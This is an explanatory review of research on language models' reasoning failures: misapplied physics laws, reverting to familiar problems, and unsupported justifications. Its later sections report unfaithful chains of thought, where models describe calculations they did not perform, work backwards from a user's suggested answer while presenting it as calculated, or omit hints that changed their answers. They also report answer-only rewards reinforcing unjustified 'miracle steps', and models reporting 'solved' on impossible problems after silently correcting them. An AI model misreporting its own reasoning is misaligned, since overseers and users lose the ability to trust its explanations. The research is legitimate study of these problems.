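*STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared recall and application on a larger scale. It combined 20,374 questions from existing tests in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4o labelled each question using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research whose levels include remembering, applying and analysing. All 16 models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, scored lower on "apply" questions than on "remember" questions in both physics and chemistry. The table shows the physics scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The instruct versions have had extra training in following instructions.

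| Qwen3 model | Remember | Apply |
|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 31.4% | 11.4% |
| 8B base | 42.1% | 19.1% |
| 14B base | 45.7% | 28.6% |
| 4B instruct | 39.3% | 25.9% |
| 8B instruct | 45.7% | 27.6% |
| 14B instruct | 52.9% | 26.3% |

Recall improved with size in both the instruct and base models, but application improved only in the base models and barely changed in the instruct models, so it is unclear from the table whether application lags further behind as models grow. The two columns also use different questions, and the "apply" questions may be harder. All 16 models did better on physics questions labelled "analyse" than on those labelled "apply", although analysing is supposed to be the more demanding level.

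In one example, Llama 3.2 3B clearly misapplied the Einstein model, in which every atom of a solid vibrates independently in three directions, giving 3N vibrations for N atoms. Asked how many ways a C60 molecule, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms, can vibrate, it cited this model and answered 180. The molecule does have 3 × 60 = 180 independent motions, but three of these move the whole molecule and three rotate it, so only 174 are vibrations. In a solid with billions of atoms, the difference of six doesn't matter.

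Another example is less convincing. On a question about which fundamental force can't be described by a pure gauge theory, Qwen3-14B's reasoning supported gravity, which was also its final answer. That answer follows from the reasoning and only disagrees with the answer key, though the researchers present it as contradicting the model's own reasoning.

The error rates in these two studies don't apply to frontier models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models are far smaller than today's leading ones. The strongest configuration fell into far fewer traps than the weakest on the altered textbook problems of Ran and colleagues. But frontier models still make the same kind of mistake. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol got all three symmetry factors right but didn't use them as the question required.

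### When the text leaves out the conditions

One possible cause is that models learn laws from text that leaves out the conditions under which they hold. The homework problem about the shell doesn't include the condition that the first part starts falling from rest, so people in the discussion songoku started had to assume something about the initial velocities to solve it. A model that has read many such problems and their solutions could easily learn to average the landing points without learning when this works.

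Pang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Reasoner*, tried to supply the missing conditions. They collected 1,124 formulas from three university textbooks, reduced them to 122 and added descriptions and definitions of the variables. For example, the entry for the electric field of a charged spherical shell of radius R gives two cases:

E = kq/r² for r ≥ R, and E = 0 for r < R.

The second case matters in one of their examples, where the task is to find the field between two charged shells with the same centre. The outer shell contributes nothing there, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 calculated a contribution from it using kq/r², the formula for points outside a shell. With the charges given, including this contribution would make the answer 50 per cent too high.

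The formula collection helped very little by itself. GPT-3.5 solved 21 of 73 problems from an introductory physics textbook when it wrote programs to do the calculations, and 22 when it also had the formulas. The collection wasn't a perfect test of this explanation, because not every entry stated a condition for using its formula. The printed entry for Kepler's third law has none and also lacks a pair of brackets, so a program that followed it literally would multiply by the central mass instead of dividing by it.

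Missing conditions also can't explain every misapplication. The superconductor question explicitly allowed *t* = 0, and the vortex prompt stated how the particles start. None of these studies measured how often training text leaves out conditions, so the evidence that these omissions cause misapplications is indirect.

### When a problem looks familiar

Another explanation is that the model applies a formula because the problem resembles something familiar, before checking whether the formula fits. GPT-4o's mistake with the Rational Root Theorem looks like this, and so do several errors in TheoPhysEval. GLM 5.3 wrongly treated one problem as equivalent to another, with and without web search. Opus 5.5 used the wrong initial data only when it could look up the paper on a similar flow. That comparison is suggestive, but it could be chance because there was only one attempt under each condition.

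Gao and colleagues tested a related effect by adding one to three irrelevant concepts, taken from other chapters, to the start of each textbook exercise. Models then failed some exercises they had previously answered correctly. The prompt still contained everything they needed, so the added text must have disrupted how they used it. But longer prompts can be harder in general, and the experiment didn't include neutral text of the same length, so the errors may have come from the extra length rather than the concepts.

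The researchers also tried to train models to choose and apply the right concept. They used reinforcement learning with several attempts at each question, and compared three versions:

- The basic version only had the model practise on the concept quizzes.
- The replacement version stepped in when every attempt at a quiz had failed. It showed the model the relevant concept, had it try again and replaced some of the failed attempts with the new ones, which also earned a bonus.
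- The matching version was also triggered when every attempt failed. It adjusted the model so that its predictions without the concept text became more like its predictions with it.

After training, the models took the tests without any concept text. The table gives the results for Qwen2-Math-7B. TheoremQA tests the use of named theorems, and OlympiadBench contains competition problems.

| Training | Textbook exercises | TheoremQA | OlympiadBench |
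|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 34.6% | 28.7% |
| Imitating written solutions | 45.0% | 44.2% | 19.7% |
| Basic version | 50.7% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Replacement version | 52.1% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| Matching version | 55.7% | 44.2% | 32.9% |

The matching version answered 13 more of the 140 textbook exercises correctly than the untrained model. Practice on the quizzes accounts for six of these, and the explicit use of concepts may account for the other seven. On OlympiadBench almost all the gain came from practice. The replacement version also helped three other small models, but only by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average.

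Gao and colleagues checked whether the models had learned to use concepts by reading the solutions to 19 exercises that both concept-based versions solved and at least one of the other two models did not. In ten cases, both solutions named the intended concept and used it correctly, without guessing or pattern matching. The other nine were mixed. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and includes only successes, and a correct concept in the text may not be what produced the answer.

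### When nothing forces a check

A model can also fail to check the conditions under which a law holds, even when it has the correct conditions available. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to encourage this check, and Gao and colleagues argue that such rewards are too coarse to teach a model which concept to use or where to use it.

Gao and colleagues tested another remedy by giving the model extra reward when its reasoning used the intended concept correctly, whether or not the final answer was right. Qwen2-Math-7B also judged the reasoning. The extra reward produced modest gains on several tests but worked less well than the replacement version. A small model may not reliably judge its own use of concepts, so this result doesn't rule out the approach.

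Pang and colleagues made the check a separate step. Their system first extracts the known quantities from a problem and reviews them against a checklist that includes units and the difference between vectors and scalars. It then looks up formulas, writes a program and reviews it against a second checklist, which includes whether the calculation uses "correct, appropriate formulas".

In one problem, a particle hits another that is at rest and twice as heavy, and the collision loses as much kinetic energy as possible. The system retrieved formulas for both elastic collisions, which conserve kinetic energy, and completely inelastic ones, in which the particles move on together. It first chose the elastic formula, which gives

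v = (m − 2m)u/(m + 2m) = −u/3.

Under the program's first formula, the particle would bounce back at a third of its original speed *u*. The review with the second checklist found that this formula was for the wrong kind of collision. The corrected program used mu/(m + 2m) = u/3, so the particle keeps moving forwards. The model had the right formula from the start but used it only after an explicit check.

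The two checklists raised GPT-3.5's score more than the formula collection did. On the 73 problems, adding the first raised the score from 30.1 to 35.2 per cent, and adding the second raised it to 38.4 per cent. Across three textbooks, the complete system scored 29.1 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 53.0 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 21.5 and 47.1 per cent for the best of the five simpler methods in the main comparison.

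The content of the checklist seems to matter. With the checklists, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 16.7 per cent of the wrong solutions and spoiled 3.9 per cent of the right ones. When simply told that its program contained an error and asked to find and fix it, the model corrected 8.7 per cent of the wrong solutions but spoiled 26 per cent of the right ones. Much of this damage probably occurred because the model was told there was an error even when the program was correct.

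But the system reduced misapplication only slightly more than other errors. Two physics students sorted GPT-3.5's failures on the 73 problems by cause. Misapplied knowledge caused 15 failures when the model only wrote programs and 12 when it used the system. Failures from missing knowledge fell from 20 to 18, and those from misunderstanding the problem fell from 17 to 15.

Pang and colleagues wrote their checklists after studying the mistakes that models made on many physics problems. One recurring mistake was confusing Coulomb's constant with the permittivity of free space, so they wrote specialised checklists for fields such as electricity. This works well for mistakes that people have already seen. But a checklist for the exploding projectile would have to include checking whether the fragments land at the same moment, and few people would think to include that before seeing a solver get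 it wrong.

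## Solving the familiar problem instead of the one asked

Strong recall can cause errors when a question resembles a well-known one. Suppose a problem is set in an invented world where force produces a constant speed (F = mv) instead of an acceleration (F = ma). A stone there falls at a constant speed, so it takes twice as long to land from a tower twice as tall. In ordinary physics, it would take only √2 times as long. A solver who has seen many falling-stone problems may answer √2 without making any mistake in the algebra.

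The pendulum solver used a true law outside its range, whereas a solver making this error uses the usual law even though the problem has replaced it. Language models may be prone to this error because they predict likely text, and the famous solution is likely to follow a question that looks like a famous problem. The changed premise may take up only a few words of the prompt.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

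*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much models depend on the familiar version of a task by changing a rule in each of 11 tasks. For example, models had to add in base 9, run Python code in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when its sum reaches nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47, a solver works out 5 + 7 = 12, which is one nine and three, writes 3 and carries 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 83. A solver who falls back on base 10 writes 82.

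A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easy check to each task, such as asking for the next number after a given one in base 9, where 20 follows 18.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently worse than on the standard ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual rules. A lower score alone is weak evidence of this, since people who fully understand base 9 also make more mistakes in it for lack of practice. The evidence is stronger when the wrong answer is exactly what the usual rule gives, as with 82 here or the speed most runs gave for Ran and colleagues' colliding balls.

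### New numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, then tested 25 models on them.

Scores differed between the new sets of questions, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had seen some of the original questions in training and that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

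The statistical evidence for these conclusions is weaker than it seems. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. Over 50 sets, the best and worst scores would differ by about 18 points by chance alone. The spread would be smaller if some questions were much easier than others, but gaps of 12 to 15 points are not surprising.

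The results from the 21 models are also weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because all the models answered the same original questions. If the original numbers make the arithmetic a little easier, nearly every model will do better on them, whether or not it has seen them before. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that models could handle the arithmetic, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the new versions was negligible.

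Adding a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer had a larger effect. For example, a question about the price of 12 pencils might mention that three are shorter than the rest. Such additions lowered scores by up to 65 per cent, and models still struggled when the prompt included worked examples with similar distractions. Chance can't explain drops of that size. But school problems rarely contain useless information, so a solver may assume that the pencils' length matters.

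A physics benchmark removes some of this doubt. In *Confidence Without Cause* (November 2026), Mishra, Sharma and Kumar wrote groups of four prompts that differ in only one detail. For most groups, they used an algebra program to prove that the detail doesn't appear in the formula for the answer. One group asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also gives the laboratory's floor area, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 J every time, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by almost two thirds between the smallest floor and the largest.

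The probability of the correct answer fell by at least 40 per cent in half of the 140 groups for Qwen, and in 23 per cent of them for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem the correct torque was 6.928 N·m, and mentioning a torque of 6.9 N·m in a separate system made the correct answer about 23,000 times less probable. Mishra and colleagues cancelled the effect in 20 strongly affected groups by switching off four attention heads in one layer of Qwen.

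Both models are small, and a change in their confidence does not always make the answer wrong. Frontier models now handle altered problems much better, as Ran and colleagues showed with their trap problems.

### Physics in three invented worlds

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, went further and replaced the laws of physics. In the easiest world, F = mv replaces F = ma. The next follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and a cart stops once nobody pushes it. In the hardest, Decay World, everything an observer can measure directly shrinks by 1 per cent per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of sealed water and the speed of a spinning top.

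The model never sees the laws themselves. It gets 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, such as that a block halts the instant someone stops pulling it, and goes through four stages:

1. **Induction.** It proposes rules that explain all the observations, without using words such as "acceleration" or "energy".
2. **Formulation.** It rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
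3. **Prediction.** It uses the rewritten rules to predict what happens in five new situations.
4. **Review.** It looks for errors in its own work from the first three stages.

Each stage ran in a new session that received only the final text of earlier stages. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went through every world five times. To pass, a model had to succeed at the first three stages and, in the first two worlds, produce a compact, well-connected set of rules. The review didn't count towards the result.

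| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

In the F = mv world, the models failed for different reasons. Gemini brought back F = ma in four of its five trials, although the observations contradict it. Claude found the right rules every time but twice lost or distorted one when rewriting them. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Judged only on the physics, the models passed 9 of the 15 trials.

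Some of the Aristotelian failures are debatable. One question asks what a feather does in a chamber without air, and the accepted answer is that no such chamber can exist. Aristotle thought so, but none of the 12 observations implies it. Zhang counts Claude's prediction that the feather would fall straight down as a slip back to modern physics. But a solver could also reach that prediction from the observation that a pebble falls faster through air than through honey. The test therefore partly measures whether a model knows Aristotle's theory.

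### The right direction with the wrong ratio

All 60 of the models' numerical predictions in Decay World had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size. According to Zhang, the models usually went wrong by treating energy as the quantity that decays and calculating everything else from it with ordinary physics.

One question concerns a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second. The observations include a spinning top that slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, which is a loss of 1 per cent per second because 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605. After 100 seconds the flywheel should therefore turn at

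200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 200 × 0.366 = 73 radians per second.

Now suppose a solver assumes that the flywheel's energy falls by 1 per cent per second. Rotational energy is ½Iω², where I measures how hard the wheel is to turn and ω is its rate of rotation, so ω is proportional to the square root of the energy. After 100 seconds, 36.6 per cent of the energy remains, and the solver gets

200 × √0.366 = 121 radians per second.

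Both answers have the flywheel slowing down, but the second answer is 65 per cent too high. The solver could have caught the mistake by applying the same method to the top. The method gives a speed of 77.8 radians per second after 50 seconds, but the observed speed was 60.5.

Getting the direction right is limited evidence of understanding, because the quantity shrinks in all four numerical questions. A model that had learned only that quantities decrease in this world would score 60 out of 60 on direction. In the F = mv world, none of the models' 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with a ratio from ordinary physics.

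Some of the wrong ratios may follow correctly from wrong rules, because the prediction stage starts from the model's own rules, and in 12 of the 15 Decay World trials those rules had already failed at induction or formulation. The clearest evidence of a slip comes from the other three trials, two by Claude and one by GPT-5.5, in which the rules passed both stages but the model still got at least one prediction wrong.

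In another question, a marble circles a heavy sphere at a distance of 1 m. The expected answer for the distance after 60 seconds is 0.55 m, because the radius shrinks by 1 per cent per second. But the observations also describe moving bodies that lose speed on their own. If the marble's motion decays like this and ordinary gravity holds, the radius shrinks by 2 per cent per second and ends at 0.30 m. The observations don't make clear whether the 1 per cent rule applies to the radius or the motion, so a model could get this question wrong even if its reasoning is careful.

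### Reviewing their own errors

The models rarely detected that something had gone wrong. The table covers the trials with a failure in at least one of the first three stages.

| World | Trials with an error | Review reported no error |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| Decay World | 15 | 10 (67%) |

A model that slips back into ordinary physics may accept the result for the same reason it made the slip. But the review was also difficult because it included only the model's three earlier responses, not the original observations, so a rule that didn't fit the observations was hard to detect. Some failures also came from using a forbidden word, which a reviewer looking for physics mistakes could easily miss.

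This is a small study by a single author, with one world at each level of difficulty and five trials per model in each world. A difference such as four passes against two could easily be chance, and Zhang presents the results only as a description of these 45 trials. Two language models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, graded the trials, and a human decided the cases where they disagreed. Any mistake that both judges made would therefore have gone unnoticed. The human sided mostly with the GPT judge on Aristotelian mechanics and mostly with the Claude judge in the F = mv world, so neither judge was reliable throughout.

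### Discovering a law by experiment

In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), models have to find unfamiliar laws by experimenting in 22 simulated worlds, with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. The model chooses where to place test particles and how fast they start, and receives slightly noisy measurements of their motion. After a limited number of rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move.

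To pass a world, the agent has to predict new trajectories with a small error and score at least 0.9 for its explanation, which another language model grades using an expert's marking scheme. The strongest of the eleven models passed only half the worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to uncover something hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't have the best explanations, so an agent can fit the data well without identifying what causes the motion.

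These failures differ from misusing a law that the question provides. When a problem states its law, the solver only has to reason from the premises to the answer. An agent that must discover the law also has to choose informative experiments, work out which quantities matter and rule out other laws that fit the same data. It may miss an invisible particle just because it never placed a test particle nearby. The pass rate therefore doesn't show how often familiar physics misled the models. Zhang's induction stage is an easier version of this task because the model gets a fixed list of observations and doesn't have to design experiments.

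### When a model rewrites the problem

A model may also alter a given quantity in an ordinary physics problem or add an assumption, often to make the problem fit a familiar pattern, and then reason correctly about the wrong situation. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this modeling drift.

In their main example, a spring launches a charged ball along a horizontal surface from A to B. The ball then follows a quarter-circle track of radius R up to O, with an electric field pushing it upwards and to the right. Its speed at B is √(gR). On the way to O, gravity takes away energy mgR and the field adds 2mgR, so

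½mv² = ½mgR − mgR + 2mgR, which gives v = √(3gR).

The model wrote that B is higher than A by R, although the surface between them is horizontal in the problem. It got v² = −gR, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The model then set the electric field to zero and continued without going back to the geometry.

Yang and colleagues argue that rewarding correct final answers does little to prevent this. They trained three small open models to write down the objects, conditions and equations of a problem before solving it. One reward was based on comparing this description with a reference. Another was based on running the solution as a program and testing, for example, whether it conserved energy. A correct final answer counted for a fifth of the total reward. The table shows scores on 120 test problems from the physics benchmark PhysReason.

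| Model | Before training | Reward for final answers only | Best alternative reward | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 28.6% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.0% | 32.8% | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.3% | 22.5% | 23.0% | 30.6% |

The gains are large, and repeating the training of the 8B model with different random seeds gave similar results. The new format also matters, since the 8B model reached only 37.3 per cent without first imitating solutions written in it. But the format wasn't enough by itself, because the same practice combined with an ordinary reward gave 32.9 per cent. These scores count correct answers, not altered conditions, so they are only indirect evidence that the models drifted less. The 8B model also scored 10 percentage points higher on a 30-question mathematics competition than it did with rewards for final answers only, but that is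 a difference of just three questions.

Changing a problem can be reasonable if the problem is impossible and the solver says so clearly. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a version with a single change that made it impossible. Each answer had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the main prompts didn't warn that a problem might be flawed.

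In one pair of problems, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. GPT-6 Astra rejected the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

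Solving valid problems and recognizing impossible ones are partly separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more valid problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 answers mentioned the flaw, and 11 solved a corrected problem, but an engineer or a program that read only the status would have missed this. AI raters classified the answers, and numerical checks confirmed that the 11 fitted a corrected version.

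Yang and Wang then retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

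## Justifications that do not support the answer

A model can answer correctly but give a justification that doesn't support the answer. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the argument or decide whether to trust the model's next answer.

### False steps, gaps and inaccurate accounts

Suppose someone simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the step is invalid, because crossing out the 5s in 15/54 also leaves 1/4, when the correct value is 5/18.

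Suppose someone checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is even for every whole number. The checks and the conclusion are correct, but three cases can't establish a claim about all whole numbers. To complete the argument, they could factor n² + n as n(n + 1), which is even because one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even.

A person may know by heart that 7 × 8 = 56 but claim to have added up seven eights. The argument is sound, since seven eights do add up to 56, but it is an inaccurate account of how the person got the answer. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful.

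Language models invent theorems and references, skip steps that cannot be filled in, and misdescribe their own calculations, probably for different reasons. Published proofs usually support the facts they need with a theorem and a reference, so a model may write a plausible theorem and reference even if neither exists. Published proofs also skip steps with phrases such as "by standard arguments", and a model can use the phrase where no standard argument works. Models may describe their own calculations inaccurately because they learn to explain from text by people, who do the same calculations differently.

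A careful reader can find a false step or a gap in a model's written justification. But a justification can have neither flaw and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, and detecting that takes an experiment.

### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Four annotators then examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the flaws behind its correct answers into six types.

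| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 only | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no reason given | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
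| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

The most common flaw was failing to check an applicability condition that happened to hold. Miracle steps, in which a correct result appears after disconnected or invalid steps that don't support it, made up 16 per cent of the total.

One problem asked for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tried two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without giving a reason. This pair is the correct answer, so a grader who looked only at the last line would have given full marks. But the model checked the pair only for n = 1, and while trying to show that no other pair works, it took f(f(n)) to be n² instead of n.

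Stronger models have the same problem. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed solutions. Flawed reasoning led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose these 32 for their tendency to produce flawed solutions.

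### Signs that the model already had the answer

A miracle step could be a point in an apparent derivation where the model recalls the answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the small model give its final answer immediately and collected the 64 answers it considered most likely. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33 to 73 per cent of the problems. They included it for 83 per cent of problems whose solutions had a miracle step and 63 per cent of those whose solutions had other flaws.

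Random guessing can't explain this. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the four benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4 per cent of the time. The problems weren't easy for the model either. It solved fewer than a fifth of them at the first attempt, even with written reasoning.

But an answer can appear on a list of 64 without having been memorised. For a problem whose answer was 809, the list also contained 807, 808 and 810. The model may have estimated only the answer's approximate size, or the search may have produced several numbers that begin with the same digits. Mang and colleagues think memorisation probably contributes but acknowledge that they have found only a correlation.

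### What a reward for the final answer teaches

If a model can jump to the right answer, training that checks only answers will reward the jump. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the model writes a group of attempts at each question. Every attempt gets a reward R of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

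A = (R − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. A careful derivation that drops a sign in the last line therefore gets the same negative advantage as nonsense.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such rewards can improve the reasoning anyway. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that faulty reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

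(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning,

−p(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning.

As long as α is greater than β, training favours correct reasoning on average. For example, suppose 20 per cent of attempts reason correctly, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the standard deviation σ is √(0.42 × 0.58) = 0.494. The average advantage is 0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for faulty reasoning.

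This result treats all faulty reasoning alike, so it may not hold for miracle steps. Suppose a few faulty attempts jump to a memorised answer and are right 95 per cent of the time. Their average advantage is (0.95 − 0.42)/0.494 = 1.07, higher than that of correct reasoning. Training would then discourage most faulty reasoning but reinforce the miracle steps.

Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on a trained 32-billion-parameter model. Earlier studies had found that an untrained model often catches up with its trained version if each gets enough attempts per question, which suggested that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model did better than the untrained one at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Correct reasoning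 became more common early in training, including on new questions. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

Mang and colleagues compared a model trained with a reward for right answers to one trained with a reward for good reasoning. For the reasoning reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria such as checking a condition or connecting one step to the next. A small model learned to score solutions against the rubric from 0 to 10, and its score became the reward. The table shows how often each flaw occurred after training.

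| Flaw | Reward for the answer | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked condition | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Harmless error | 67 | 118 |

Harmless errors probably increased because the solutions became longer and more detailed. On AIME 2024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent.

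Of the solutions to which the rubric reward gave the top score of 10, 17.6 per cent were flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the finished solutions, although manual checks showed that it didn't favour the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues didn't test Gemini as a judge without the rubrics, so some of the improvement may come from Gemini's greater ability rather than from the rubrics.

The two studies are compatible. Rewarding a model's answers can improve its reasoning compared with no such training, and rewarding the reasoning directly can improve it further.

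### Explanations that describe a different calculation

Even a flawless derivation may not describe how the model got its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum, while a parallel route computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned that explanation from text, separately from learning to add.

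In another experiment, the model had to multiply a cosine by 5 and round the result down. It couldn't calculate the cosine, but the prompt said that the user had got 4 as the answer. The model worked backwards from that answer to get 0.8 for the cosine. Its written solution then presented 0.8 as a calculated value and used it to reach 4.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same behaviour without planting an answer. The researchers asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. Even a model with a wrong fact about X should answer yes to one and no to the other. Instead, models sometimes systematically answered yes to both or no to both, each time with a coherent argument. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards one answer that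 the model then justifies, though they call the evidence preliminary.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that ordinary models gave justifications that did not support their answers in up to 13 per cent of question pairs. The rate was much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also found models using subtly illogical steps to make speculative answers to hard mathematics problems look proven.

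Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gives a less favourable picture of the same two reasoning models. Researchers added hints to the questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a summary by the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞. Claude's chains of thought were about 1.4 times as long when they left the hint out, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more accurate.

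The results differ so much because the studies measured different things. Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often models contradicted themselves on ordinary questions, and Claude seldom did. Anthropic counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in those the explanation usually didn't mention the hint.

### How much the answer depends on the written steps

If a model uses its written steps to reach the answer, changing the steps should affect the answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted faults into chains of thought for mathematics problems and had 13 models complete the solutions. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60 per cent but had a much smaller effect on larger ones. Skipped steps lowered small models' accuracy by about 10 per cent, and unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by at most 6 per cent.

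Small models therefore depended heavily on the numbers in the text. The results of larger models are harder to interpret, because those models may have corrected the error or may not have needed the faulty line. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models usually coped with such changes but that the changes affected how efficiently they reasoned, which suggests they were using the text.

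A 2025 study of open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the written steps had almost no effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions, according to Quanta Magazine. Removing half of the steps barely lowered performance.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models from scratch on a formal reasoning task. Replacing the correct reasoning in the training examples with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make the models worse at the task. Models trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes wrote invalid steps alongside correct solutions.

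Despite these results, models do need written steps for long sums like those of Sinha and colleagues. A chain of thought can contain both numbers that later steps use and remarks that nothing depends on, and readers can't tell which is which from the wording.

### Experts grade the proofs

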